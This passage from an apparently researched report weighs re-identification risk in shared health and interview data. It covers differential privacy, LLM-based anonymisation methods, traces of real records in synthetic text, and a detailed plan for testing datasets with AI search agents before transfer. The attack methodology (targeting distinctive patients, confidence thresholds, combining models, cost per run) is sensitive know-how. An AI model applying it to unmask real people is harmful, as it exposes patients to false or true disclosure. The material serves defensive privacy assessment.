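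The EDPB makes the same distinction in its No Inference criterion, and its comparison of a release with and without the person's record closely resembles the definition of differential privacy. In a footnote, the board calls the two versions A(D) and A(D′), which is almost the notation used in that definition.

The board allows two other kinds of proof. A holder can trace how someone would reach the conclusion. If the original data is gone, the holder can also show that general knowledge would have led to the same result.

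The legal test differs from the mathematical one in two ways. First, the board counts a conclusion against the data only if it could affect the person's rights or interests, whereas differential privacy covers every possible result, however trivial. Second, the board sets no numerical threshold. It says a conclusion depends on the person's record if the release leads to a "significantly different" belief, one on which somebody might act. At ε = 0.1, a belief of 50% can rise to at most 52%, which few people would call significant, but at ε = 5 it can rise to 99.3%. A small ε for each person is therefore strong evidence that a release meets the criterion, but a sharer who uses a large ε still has to argue that its release does.

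Anyone who runs the board's comparison on a noisy release should also repeat it many times. Two releases will differ because of the noise even if the person's record has no influence, and they may look alike by chance even if it does. A fair test compares how often each result appears with and without the record.

### Small groups

The noise on a count does not depend on the size of the group. At ε = 1, an error of 3 is 20% of a group of 15 patients but only 0.002% of a group of 150,000. Detailed tables lose the most accuracy because they divide people into many small groups.

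Near and Darais show the effect with population counts for one census district in Massachusetts. At ε = 1, the likely error was larger than the district's whole American Indian population, so the noise could reduce the published figure to zero. The larger groups were hardly affected. They also trained models on census data to predict what type of housing people lived in, and accuracy was lower for racial minorities than for the majority at every ε they tried. Changing all negative counts to zero because they look absurd introduces another error, since it makes small groups appear larger on average than they are.

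Members of small groups are also the easiest to expose, as the census reconstruction showed. A higher ε would make the statistics about them more accurate but protect them less. A hospital that studies a rare disease may find no value of ε that gives both useful results and a meaningful guarantee. It may do better to keep the data and let approved researchers work on it under supervision.

### Free text

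None of this applies directly to the nurse's notes, because the hospital can add 1.2 to a count but not to a phrase such as "Judges at national orchid shows". The unit of privacy is also unclear. Near and Darais give the example of an email in which one person writes about another, where it is uncertain whose privacy is at stake. They conclude that defining the unit for text, images and video can be difficult or even impossible.

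Engineers who train models on text often apply differential privacy to one document at a time because documents can be counted. Kulynych and colleagues warn that the guarantee then covers each document rather than each person, whose details may appear in many. For example, thirty notes by six nurses might mention that a patient, Edith Frost, grows orchids, and so might her sister's file. If the hospital trains a model with this guarantee and uses it to generate artificial notes for sharing, each original note is covered, but the artificial notes could still reveal the hobby that identifies her.

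## Do rewriting and synthetic data protect people described in text?

Rewriting usually protects people better than masking names, because it can also change ordinary details that could identify someone. Synthetic text, which a model writes to imitate real records, lets an organisation share data without releasing the originals. But rewriting removes only the clues the rewriter looks for, and synthetic text can contain traces of the original records. Both methods may also drop facts the recipient needs or get them wrong.

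### One model attacks and another rewrites

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced adversarial anonymisation. One model reads a text, tries to infer a fixed list of facts about the writer and explains which words led to each guess. A second model rewrites those words. The first model then tries again on the new version, and the process repeats until that model can infer nothing more or a set number of rounds is reached.

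Suppose Edith Frost writes in a patient survey: "I missed judging the orchids this year because my radiotherapy clashed with the end-of-term book returns."

| Round | Attacker's guess | New ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | School librarian, from "end-of-term book returns" | "clashed with a busy time for returns" |
| 2 | Works in a library or shop, from "returns" | "clashed with a busy time at work" |
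| 3 | Nothing about her job | No change |

The result reads naturally, and the hospital can still learn from it that treatment disrupted her work. But it also still mentions the orchids. The researchers' list contained the same eight attributes as their 2023 Reddit study, such as age, location and occupation, so a loop using that list isn't directed to hide a hobby.

The researchers tested the method on 426 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the listed facts from the original text, 66.3% after masking with Microsoft's Azure tool, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. For example, a model may guess that someone who discusses lipstick is a woman even if the text no longer mentions her sex.

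A rewriter without the attacker's feedback did worse after five rounds than one with feedback did after two. Precise details were easier to hide than broad ones. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 identified the city correctly in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after Azure's masking, but it still identified the country correctly in 46.1%.

Fifty volunteers rated samples of the rewritten text much higher than Azure's output for readability (0.89 against 0.38, on a scale up to 1) and for preserving meaning (0.73 against 0.47). The meaning score fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three. The volunteers judged short online comments, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether a researcher could still use a rewritten interview.

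### The list of facts to hide

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this method depends on its list. They generated texts about invented Americans with realistic combinations of traits, and had GPT-4.1 attack the rewritten versions without web search. They counted a person as re-identified if the attacker recovered a direct identifier, or if its correct guesses gave it more than a 1 in 5 chance of picking the right person from the US population.

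| List given to the rewriter | Re-identified, details in standard form | Re-identified, details in unusual form |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 attributes used in the test | 2% | 18% |
| Those 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% |
| A generic list from the masking tool Presidio | 56% | 84% |
| No anonymisation | 100% | 98% |

With the generic list, the loop did worse than asking GPT-4.1 once to remove personal information. That single request left 26% re-identified in the standard-form texts and 58% in the others. Only the researchers could supply the perfect list, because they had written the test.

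### Preserving usefulness or planting false clues

The loop also doesn't account for what the recipient wants to do with the text. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) adds a model that checks whether the text is still useful for that purpose. The system, RUPTA, first rewrites a text until the right person is no longer among an attacking model's top guesses. It then restores as much useful detail as it can without letting the attack succeed again. The sharer has to specify who the person is and what task the text must support.

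The researchers used celebrity biographies and chose a simple task, classifying each person's occupation:

| Method | Celebrities identified | Occupations classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 100% | 99.6% |
| Azure masking | 78.2% | 92.5% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 52.9% | 92.0% |
| IncogniText | 58.1% | 88.3% |
| RUPTA | 52.7% | 96.0% |

RUPTA preserved more useful information than adversarial anonymisation for about the same protection, but the attacker still named more than half of the celebrities. On Reddit comments, where the attacker guessed personal details such as sex and location, RUPTA cut the attacker's success rate from 49.8% to 35.8%. Accuracy in identifying occupations also fell, from 58.5% to 35.8%, though adversarial anonymisation reduced it further, to 21.3%. Reddit users mostly hint at their jobs rather than stating them, and the same hints may reveal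 other personal details.

In IncogniText, by Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024), a model rewrites text to suggest a false personal detail, such as a low income for someone with a middle income. The user or the software picks the false detail. The rewriting stops once an attacking model guesses the detail wrongly, which took 1.3 rounds on average.

In the researchers' own tests, IncogniText cut correct guesses from 71.2% to 7.2% on invented conversations and from 73.0% to 12.8% on real Reddit posts. Adversarial anonymisation cut them to 43.2% and 40.8%, respectively. A model also scored the texts for meaning, readability and invented content. IncogniText received 92.2 out of 100 on the conversations and 87.5 on the posts, compared with 98.8 and 98.0 for adversarial anonymisation.

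IncogniText probably did worse on the celebrities because the goal was different. A false clue can hide one fact, but a biography contains many others that point to the same person. False clues also suit a person posting online better than a hospital sharing data. Frikha and colleagues argue that writers want these changes, but the changes would leave a researcher studying income and health with wrong incomes.

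### Rewritten interviews against search agents

The attackers in all these tests worked without web search. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested several anonymisation methods against three agents that could search the web. They used 53 of Anthropic's published interviews, chosen because an agent had already traced each one to a person or small group. To measure how useful the anonymised interviews remained, they counted how many of 4,758 combinations of facts about the speakers and their views a reader could still recover.

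| Method | Interviews re-identified by each agent, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio masking | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with an expanded list | 0 to 7 | 72.0–76.1% |

AURA is the researchers' own method. A model with web search first looks for details that could identify this particular speaker and adds them to the standard list of eight. In Frost's case, it could add orchid judging. AURA then runs the attack-and-rewrite loop to find the risky passages, drafts several replacements for only those passages, and chooses the version that reveals least.

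The expanded list accounts for most of the extra protection. When AURA used only the eight standard attributes, the agents re-identified 3 to 14 speakers. The detailed instruction protected people less than the short one, perhaps because it also specified what the model should preserve.

This is the best available evidence that rewriting helps against search agents, but the test was small, and the researchers had designed one of AURA's checks specifically for Anthropic's interviews. The strongest of the three agents still found 6 or 7 of the 53 speakers. The comparison also left out RUPTA and IncogniText. In *AgentDoxx*, where a model replaced true details with false ones, search agents still identified about a third of the speakers on average.

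### Traces of real records in synthetic text

A hospital can also share synthetic notes. It might train a model on its real notes and have it write new ones, or give a model each real note and ask for a new version. The result is not necessarily anonymous, even if no synthetic patient corresponds to a real one, because the model draws on real patients' notes and may reproduce identifying details from some of them.

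In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether traces of training texts survive in synthetic data. They prepared 1,000 test texts, known as canaries, and added about half of them, 12 times each, to a collection of film reviews or news articles. They then trained a model on this data and had it write a synthetic collection as large as the original. An attacker who saw only the synthetic collection had to work out which canaries the model had trained on.

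The best attack counted pairs of neighbouring words. Training the model on a canary made that canary's word pairs slightly more common in its output. With ordinary-looking canaries, the attack reached an AUC of 0.74 for the reviews and 0.68 for the news, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model rarely copied long phrases, so a search for copied sentences would have missed most of these traces.

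The attack shows only that a text was in the training data. The attacker must already have the text, and in this audit also had the rest of the training data. Repeating each canary also made the attack easier. Still, membership alone can be sensitive if the records come from a psychiatric clinic. Attacks with direct access to the model were far more successful, with an AUC above 0.9, so a hospital that shares synthetic notes should keep the model that generated them private.

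Very strange canaries left few traces because the model seldom wrote anything like them. Canaries that began ordinarily and ended unusually were among the easiest to detect. A nurse's note that starts routinely and ends by mentioning orchid judging follows a similar pattern.

Other traces of a real record may be spread too thinly across the synthetic text for word counts to detect. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes an audit that trains a second model on the synthetic text. If that model assigns a higher probability to the real record than to a similar record that was not used to produce the synthetic text, the text contains information about the real record.

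How the sharer asks for a new version also matters. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) added 100 fake patients, each taking a drug with an invented name, to a set of computer-generated patient records. They trained models on different versions of the records and measured how strongly each model had memorised the drugs.

Removing names and addresses did little to protect patients, because it left in drug names, which aren't standard identifiers. Simply asking for a paraphrase could preserve all of these details, and in one example the new version kept the patient's name, address and drug. Asking for rare details to be replaced with plausible alternatives protected patients much better. Models trained on that text also predicted unseen medical records better than those trained on plain paraphrases.

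However, the replacements can be medically odd. In the same example, the rewriter replaced the invented drug with imatinib, a real cancer drug, although the patient's only listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model trained on many such records could learn false links between drugs and diseases.

### What differential privacy adds and costs

Unlike these methods, differential privacy can limit what a future attacker could learn, if the sharer applies it while training the model that writes the synthetic text. Training then caps how much each record can change the model and adds random noise. The limit covers everything the model writes, however much text the recipient collects. Other differentially private methods skip this training and instead add noise when choosing among texts the model writes.

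The main drawback of differential privacy is lower quality. Zhao and colleagues trained models directly on the records with ε = 8. These models revealed little about the planted drugs, even those that appeared 64 times, but predicted medical records worse than most of the alternatives. The formal guarantee was also weak. At ε = 8, an attacker's confidence that a particular record was used in training can rise from 0.1% to about 75%, and the guarantee covered each record rather than each patient. The low leakage is therefore evidence of protection against the attacks the researchers tried, and the guarantee adds little further assurance.

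The guarantee also does not cover anything the model learned before the sharer trained it. *SynBench* (2025) warns that this earlier training data may already have included many public test collections. A method may therefore look better on public reviews than it would on hospital notes that no model has seen.

Adding noise to individual words works worse. Li and colleagues tested a method that randomly replaces words, with a separate ε for each one. At ε = 10 per word, the agents identified nobody, but none of the useful information survived. At ε = 140, they identified 4 to 10 of the 53 speakers, and 59.3% of the information survived. AURA has no formal guarantee, but it preserved more information than this and let the agents identify fewer speakers. The ε values add up across words, so at 140 per word the total for a 1,000-word interview could reach 140,000.

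### Clinical facts that go missing

Even software that only removes identifiers can damage medical notes. Aghakasiri and colleagues ran several tools on 204 Canadian referral letters and 2,000 American discharge summaries. For three tools on each collection, a computer scientist and a physician examined 500 words that the tool had wrongly removed. They judged whether each removal changed clinical information, such as a medication, diagnosis or test result.

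The share that did so looks worst for some tools that made few mistakes overall. Multiplying it by each tool's total number of wrong removals gives a rough estimate of the damage per note:

| Notes | Tool | Wrong removals | Share changing clinical information | Estimated changes per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 18% | 2 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 3% | 4 |
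| Referral letters | Deidentify, adapted | 18,485 | 4% | 4 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 50,158 | 50% | 13 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 53% | 4 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 31,381 | 89% | 14 |

Llama 3.3, the only large language model of the four, probably did the least damage to the letters, but it did about three times as much damage to the summaries as ClinicalBERT. ClinicalBERT had an advantage on the summaries because its developers had trained it on notes from the same collection. The physicians rated between 68% and 87% of the clinical changes as serious.

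Such losses are hard to detect automatically. An earlier measure compares the diagnosis codes that software predicts before and after redaction, but its results barely matched the experts' judgements. A patient's job or family history can affect treatment without changing any code. A language model compared the two versions passage by passage, and its scores had a correlation with the experts' of 0.78 on the letters and 0.40 on the summaries, where 1 is perfect.

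### Matching the protection to the use

If the university only wants to count something, such as how many patients sleep badly, it doesn't need the notes. The hospital can have a model read them on its own computers, check a sample of the answers by hand and release the totals with differential privacy. Any mistakes the model makes will affect the totals, but nobody outside the hospital sees the notes.

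Synthetic notes are a reasonable choice for training a model, since no single note has to be true. Differentially private training suits a hospital that needs a formal limit and can accept a weaker model. Replacing rare details gives better models but no such limit. In either case, the hospital should test the trained model on real notes held back for the purpose. When Zhao and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of the training text, higher ratings tended to go with worse models.

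Close reading is the hardest use to protect, because a researcher who studies how patients describe their illness needs accurate details and the patients' own words. Synthetic notes and planted falsehoods are therefore unsuitable. Rewriting with a list tailored to each speaker is the best option for text that must leave the hospital, but it loses about a quarter of the useful information and most of the value of direct quotation. For patients with an unusual job or hobby, letting the researcher read the original under supervision is safer.

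## How likely is re-identification after a real data transfer?

Nobody knows how often recipients re-identify people in the data they receive. Success rates from experiments tend to overstate the everyday risk, because experiments begin after someone has decided to try, and many include only people whom a search could find. After an ordinary transfer, the recipient may never try, and many people in the file may have left nothing online to match. But much of the evidence that real attacks are rare dates from before language models made attempts easy, and a recipient who identifies someone without telling anyone may never be noticed.

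### Four conditions

A recipient learns who a record describes only if four conditions hold. Someone with access must try. An outside source must connect the person's name with details in the record. The method must choose the right person, and the attacker must be able to tell that it has. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, treat the attempt as a separate factor in the overall risk. The other conditions can be multiplied in the same way:

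chance of re-identification = chance of an attempt × chance that the person is findable × chance that the method succeeds × chance that the attacker recognises the right answer

Suppose a hospital sends a university 10,000 patients' records, and there is a 5% chance that someone there tries to identify all the patients. Suppose also that 10% of patients are findable, the method succeeds for 45% of those, and the attacker trusts 90% of the correct answers. Each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so an average patient's risk is their product, 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.45 × 0.90, or about 0.2%. The patients' risks aren't independent, because they all depend on whether someone makes the attempt. There is a 95% chance that nobody tries and a 5% chance of an attempt that identifies about 400 people.

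These numbers are invented, and the chance that a recipient attempts re-identification is the hardest to estimate from real data. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* describes a way to grade datasets by risk factors found in published attacks. The grades can show whether a table resembles ones that people have attacked successfully, but they can't be used to estimate the chance of an attempt, because published attacks don't reveal how many recipients never tried. The procedure also concentrates on tables, so it would be little help in assessing a nurse's notes.

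Language models can raise all four chances because they make attempts easier, search more sources, compare candidates better and estimate how likely each match is to be correct. An attempt doesn't have to be deliberate, as the unrequested matches in the InferLink test showed.

### When most people are not findable

Even an accurate method produces mostly wrong names if few of the people in a file are findable. The attacker's precision is

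precision = πr / (πr + (1−π)f)

Here π is the share of targets who have a findable match, and recall, r, is the share of those targets whom the attacker identifies correctly. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of targets without a findable match for whom the attacker still names someone.

The table uses a recall (r) of 45% and a false-positive rate (f) of 0.5% for a file of 10,000 people. The recall is about what Lermen and colleagues achieved at 99% precision when they matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts. The false-positive rate is an assumption, because every target in that test had a match.

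| Share findable (π) | Findable people | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 4,500 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 45 | 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 45 | 50 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 or 5 | 50 | 8% |

The method is equally good in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer people to identify correctly and more chances to name someone wrongly.

The 100% in the top row is slightly too high because the formula leaves out cases where the right person is findable but the attacker chooses someone else. Lermen and colleagues account for these by adding a second error rate, for wrong answers about findable people. If that rate is also 0.5%, precision falls to 99% in the top row but hardly changes when only 1% of people are findable.

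The same problem raises the cost of each correct name. At $1 to $4 per attempt, searching for all 10,000 people would cost $10,000 to $40,000. If 1% are findable, that is about $220 to $890 per correct name, and the attacker still has to separate 45 right answers from 50 wrong ones.

An attacker can improve these odds by being more selective. If 1% of people are findable and recall stays the same, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.05% for precision to reach 90%. A stricter confidence threshold can lower that rate, but usually lowers recall too. The attacker can also choose better targets, as Li did with the Anthropic interviews. If the attacker picks out records with unusual jobs or hobbies and 20% of those people are findable, precision rises to 96%. The few people in a file who stand out can therefore face a high risk even when the average risk is low.

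In *AgentDoxx*, the strongest models' confident answers were usually right, but everyone had a public page. Such answers would probably be right less often in a group where only some people have public pages, such as Anthropic's real interviewees, of whom the same researchers could match only 3.4%.

### Who a wrong match hurts

Suppose an agent at the university links Edith Frost's record to a different orchid judge, Ruth Vale. The university now believes that Vale has breast cancer. She may never have been a patient at the hospital, in which case nobody there would have considered her privacy when preparing the file. She would also struggle to correct the mistake, because the hospital can't say whose record it is without exposing Frost.

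Bit by Bit's *Understanding and managing informational risk* lists job loss, embarrassment, depression and arrest among the possible harms of disclosing personal information. A false match can cause the same harms if someone believes it. The precision an attacker needs depends on their purpose. An advertiser loses little by sending half its leaflets to the wrong people, but an employer trying to find out who wrote a complaint may dismiss someone who didn't write it.

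Checking a match can also do harm. El Emam and colleagues explain that an attacker may have to contact the person, or ask relatives, co-workers or neighbours. Someone who asks Vale's neighbours about her cancer spreads the claim whether or not it is true.

### Few attacks on properly de-identified data

The sceptics' best-known evidence is the 2011 review by El Emam and colleagues, who screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks in which someone had re-identified people. The average success rate was 26% overall and 34% for health data. However, many of the attacks were small, and the margins of error were very wide. For health data, the plausible range ran from 0% to 74%.

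The data holder had followed an existing de-identification standard in only two of the 14 attacks. One matched British census records to a household survey, and the statistical office confirmed eight matches. The other, the American test on about 15,000 patient records, had a success rate of 0.013%. In the remaining attacks, the data still contained details such as full birth dates, postcodes or search queries.

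The average is a poor guide to risk and could be too high or too low. Some researchers tried to identify as many people as possible, while others stopped after one. The review counts Governor Weld as one success out of 135,000, although Sweeney was looking only for Weld. Researchers may also leave unsuccessful attacks unpublished, and people with bad motives may hide successful ones. The reviewers calculated that 23 unpublished attacks with a 10% success rate would be enough to lower the average significantly.

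In *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) later disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four authors did paid or unpaid consulting on de-identification. They therefore had an interest in its reputation, but they had concluded only that the evidence was insufficient to show whether de-identification works.

Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argues that even the most famous re-identification attack was less certain than it looked. The Cambridge voter list covered only about 55% of the city's residents. Barth-Jones estimates a chance of about 35% that an unlisted man shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code, and so would have matched the health record equally well. The match was convincing because Weld had collapsed in public at a graduation ceremony, and newspapers had reported which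 hospital treated him, what tests he had and that the diagnosis was flu.

This is a good argument against trusting a match just because it is unique in an incomplete list. It is less reassuring about search agents, because they can look for the kind of news report that confirmed Weld's record.

Barth-Jones also calculates that under Safe Harbor, with only a birth year and the first three digits of the ZIP code, the same attack would have left Weld among about 7,300 men aged 50. Sweeney estimated in 2007 that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code could identify 0.04% of Americans. But these figures cover only those three demographic details, and a long medical history or a note about orchids gives an attacker much more to work with. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, which describes a re-identification of patients in hospital data from Maine and Vermont, calls for more rigorous research into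 the weaknesses of Safe Harbor.

### Would an attacker bother?

In *Tragedy of the Data Commons*, Yakowitz (2011) knew of only one re-identification done for a purpose other than demonstrating the risk. In that case, news organisations used court records to name doctors in a database of disciplinary actions. She knew of no case in which someone re-identified a person to exploit or humiliate them.

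Her explanation is that criminals and marketers have easier options. Hackers had already taken eight million records from Virginia's prescription database, and companies sold mailing lists of people with particular illnesses. Sharing an anonymous file adds little risk if an attacker can get the same information with names attached.

In an Illinois court case, a newspaper asked the state for cancer registry data containing only the type of cancer, the ZIP code and the date of diagnosis. Sweeney, as an expert witness for the state, correctly identified 18 of 20 patients. Yakowitz replies that Sweeney had found likely patients in about $2,000 worth of other data, and used the registry only to check them. That makes the registry less important, but confirmation still matters to anyone who needs to be sure of a patient's identity, as the Weld case shows.

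The court rejected the state's argument because the identifications had depended on Sweeney's expertise. Yakowitz similarly thought it unlikely that an attacker would learn the mathematics behind the Netflix attack. That reasoning is weaker now that agents can carry out a similar attack from instructions in plain English. Attackers do still have easier options, since buying or stealing a named record takes less work than identifying an anonymous one. But those options aren't available when the information exists nowhere else, as with an employee's complaints in a research interview.

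### Known cases from 2025 and 2026

A limited news search found no case from 2025 or 2026 in which someone outside research used AI to re-identify people in shared or leaked data. A thorough search of court records and regulators' files might reveal one.

The nearest cases do not involve an outsider re-identifying people after a data transfer. The Greek news site Madata.GR's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη αποκαλύπτει ταυτότητες* (2026) reports that AI played a decisive part in locating people who had evaded capture for years. Those identifications had real consequences, but they were of fugitives rather than people in a shared dataset. The Italian fine against IQVIA, as Hennis describes it, did not involve an outsider identifying patients.

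### What the lack of cases can show

Yakowitz argues that until there is evidence of re-identification, policymakers should assume it does not happen. She points out that secret misuse of data often comes to light through whistleblowers or investigations, and that identity theft in the United States fell to its lowest recorded level in 2010.

Identity theft is a poor measure of re-identification because an insurer that works out who has diabetes, or an employer that works out who criticised a manager, doesn't need to impersonate anyone. The recipient can also re-identify people entirely on its own computers, where the sharer can't see the searches or the results. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. The story is unconfirmed, but a banker who did this would have good reason to hide it.

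If each re-identification independently had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of 100 had done so. The absence of known cases is therefore reasonable evidence against a large wave of public exposures, but weak evidence against occasional re-identifications that stay private.

Ohm gives another reason not to rely on the past: each successful link adds to what an attacker knows, which makes people in the next dataset easier to identify. Ohm fears that this will eventually connect almost everyone to a damaging secret, and calls the result a "database of ruin". Yakowitz replies that named data will grow even faster, so attackers will have less need for anonymous files. But more named data also gives attackers more to match against, so her reply partly supports Ohm's point.

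Falling costs weaken the sceptics' case most directly. El Emam and colleagues note the general assumption that a low chance of success discourages people from trying. That is plausible when each attempt takes a specialist several hours, but much less so when an agent can make one for a few dollars, because a curious or careless recipient can then afford to fail many times. Success rates measured when attempts were more expensive may still be right for the same method and data, but the number of attempts may rise.

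### What withholding data costs

The sceptics are more convincing when they describe what society loses if data sharing stops. Yakowitz cites economists who used a shared survey to compare Black and white babies at nine months. They found no difference in cognitive skills, and traced almost all of the later gap in test scores to social and environmental causes. Other researchers used such data to study how work requirements and time limits affected people on welfare.

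Yakowitz compares this data to common land. Each person can avoid a small risk by withdrawing their record and still benefit from research on everyone else's. If many people do so, the data becomes less useful for everyone. She also warns that public bodies can use privacy as an excuse to withhold figures that would embarrass them.

Asking everyone for consent doesn't fully solve the problem. El Emam and colleagues note that people who agree differ from those who refuse in age, income and other ways, so relying on consent biases the results. Contacting patients whose records are decades old may also be impractical. And if de-identifying data no longer brings a legal benefit, organisations have less reason to do it and may share more identifiable records instead.

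Altering the data too heavily is also harmful. Barth-Jones warns that k-anonymity can distort relationships between variables, which researchers may not notice, and so lead to bad medical decisions.

These losses are a reason to accept some risk, but they don't show that any particular file is safe. Research also benefits the public, while the harm from re-identification falls on the person identified.

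A hospital can also share records without sending a copy, by letting approved researchers work on them in a secure environment that blocks other datasets. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* found no published re-identification methods designed for such a setting. A researcher might still recognise a neighbour in a note, but could not run a search agent over 10,000 notes.

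## What tests should a dataset pass before it is transferred?

Before a transfer, the sharer should try to identify people in the file, using the tools and information that likely attackers would have. Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers do this with AI agents before releasing a dataset, since nobody can undo a public release. If the attempt succeeds, the file is not anonymous, but a failure shows only that one kind of attack rarely works.

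### Likely attackers

Suppose the hospital plans to send the university coded records and nurses' notes on 10,000 patients. It should begin by listing who might try to identify them and what information each attacker would have:

| Possible attacker | What the attacker has | How to imitate the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Curious analyst at the university | The file and a search agent | Give an agent one record at a time and access to the web |
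| Analyst who works offline | The file and whatever a model learned in training | Run the same models without web access |
| Insurer that later receives the file | Its own named medical records | Match the tables with ordinary software, then have a model examine the unclear cases |
| Patient's colleague | The file and a few facts, such as a birthday and the month of an operation | Add those facts to the agent's instructions |

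Britain's motivated intruder test, which assumes an attacker with no prior knowledge, is a sensible minimum. But used alone, it would miss attackers who already know something about the people in the dataset, such as an insurer or a colleague.

The hospital should try to re-identify patients from the exact file it plans to send, combined with anything it has already released about them. Otherwise it could miss a combination like the two hospital tables that exposed Alice.

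### Patients who stand out

A random sample may contain almost none of the people at greatest risk of being identified. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 patients have a rare job, an unusual hobby or an illness that made the local news, and a search agent could identify 20 of them. A random sample of 300 patients has a 54% chance of missing all 20.

The hospital could instead test 150 of the 200 unusual patients and 150 of the other 9,800. This sample would include, on average, 15 of the 20 identifiable people. The hospital must report the two groups separately, because a combined average would overstate the risk for the whole file and understate it for the unusual patients.

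Nurses who know the patients can help choose the unusual group, and a model can search the notes for distinctive details. Both will miss some unusual patients, which is one reason to test ordinary patients as well.

### Finding out which answers are right

The hospital already has the best answer key, which is the list that matches codes to names. The testers do not need to see the list, because a hospital employee can check their guesses against it.

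A test on real records can itself leak data. A search agent may type a patient's job, illness and hobby into a search engine run by another company. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, but the agent's searches would still go to that company. The hospital could instead download likely sources first, such as staff directories and club newsletters, and let the agent search only those copies. This keeps the searches inside the hospital, but the agent will miss any page the hospital did not download.

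Volunteers can agree to a test on the live web, but their results may not apply to the whole file. They may be more open about themselves than other patients, which would make them easier to find.

The third option is realistic synthetic records like the *AgentDoxx* interviews. For example, a model could invent notes about hospital staff who agree to take part. The success rate would measure how well the agents use clues, but not how many real patients have left such clues online.

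Testers can also mix records of wholly invented patients in with the real ones to measure the agent's false-positive rate, since any name it gives for an invented patient is wrong. This rate strongly affects precision when few people can be identified. The invented records must resemble the real ones, or the agent may abstain only because they look odd.

A sharer that has no record of the true identities can still count convincing matches, as *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* did with the AOL searches, but it cannot calculate recall because it does not know how many of the other people could have been identified.

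### Running the attack

The hospital should test the dataset with several current models, because different models identify different people. In *AgentDoxx*, after the researchers replaced true details with false ones, the best of 12 configurations identified 57% of the 143 interviewees, and 69% were identified by at least one configuration. A determined attacker can also try several models, although each one adds wrong names as well as right ones.

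Each model should be tested both with and without web search, because a confidence threshold that works with search may be useless without it. When the researchers turned off search for Kimi K3, the share of interviews with a confident answer fell from 39% to 12%, but more than 93% of its confident answers were still correct. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without search, and the share of its "very high" confidence answers that were correct fell from 99% to 55%.

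The hospital should choose these thresholds on one group of records and measure the results on another. If it uses the same records for both, it may pick a threshold that happens to suit those patients. In their test on split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues tuned the attack on one dataset and measured the final results on another.

A single run per person is not enough, because an agent may search for different things each time. *AgentDoxx* repeated its runs on 72 of Anthropic's real interviews, and only 42 passed its consistency check. Repeat runs also help because an agent that finds nothing in one run may find the right page in another.

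### A budget for each person

The hospital should fix the budget before it sees any results, or it may stop as soon as the file looks safe. The most thorough agent in *AgentDoxx* read an average of 147,000 tokens per interview and wrote about 10,000. Tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies measure and charge for text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a run of that length would cost

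0.147 × $8 + 0.010 × $40 ≈ $1.60

plus any search fees. Testing 300 patients with four models, three times each, would take 3,600 runs and cost about $5,800. That is a modest sum for a hospital about to share 10,000 medical records, though a small charity might have to test fewer people.

*AgentDoxx* found that GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 25% to 39% when its reasoning effort was raised from minimal to high. Longer runs did not always help, though. The five best configurations were about equally accurate, although their average times ranged from 41 to 258 seconds. The hospital should therefore test the dataset with two different limits on computation. If the higher limit identifies more people, an attacker who uses even more computation might identify others.

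### Comparing people, algorithms and agents

A skilled investigator should attack some of the same records, perhaps 30 for two hours each. The hospital should also run a conventional matching algorithm on the structured columns.

These comparisons help the hospital decide what to change. If the algorithm identifies patients by itself, the columns are too detailed and restricting AI would not help. If only the agents succeed, the identifying details are probably in the notes. If the investigator finds people whom the agents missed, the hospital should not treat the agents' failures as evidence that the dataset is safe.

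### Scoring the answers

The main result should be recall at high precision, because overall accuracy and precision can understate the risk. Suppose an agent names someone for 100 of 300 patients and is right about 20. Its accuracy over all 300 is about 7%, and four out of five names are wrong. But if 15 of the 20 correct names are among the 16 answers the agent marked as very confident, an attacker who keeps only those 16 has 94% precision and 5% recall, and can believe nearly every name on the list.

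Small tests cannot measure precision well. The 90% precision that Lermen and colleagues report for Hacker News users is based on 251 names and has a confidence interval of 86% to 93%. If a hospital's agent gave ten names and nine were right, precision would also be 90%, but the interval would be about 60% to 98%. Showing 99% precision takes about 300 names, all correct, so most sharers should use a target of 90%.

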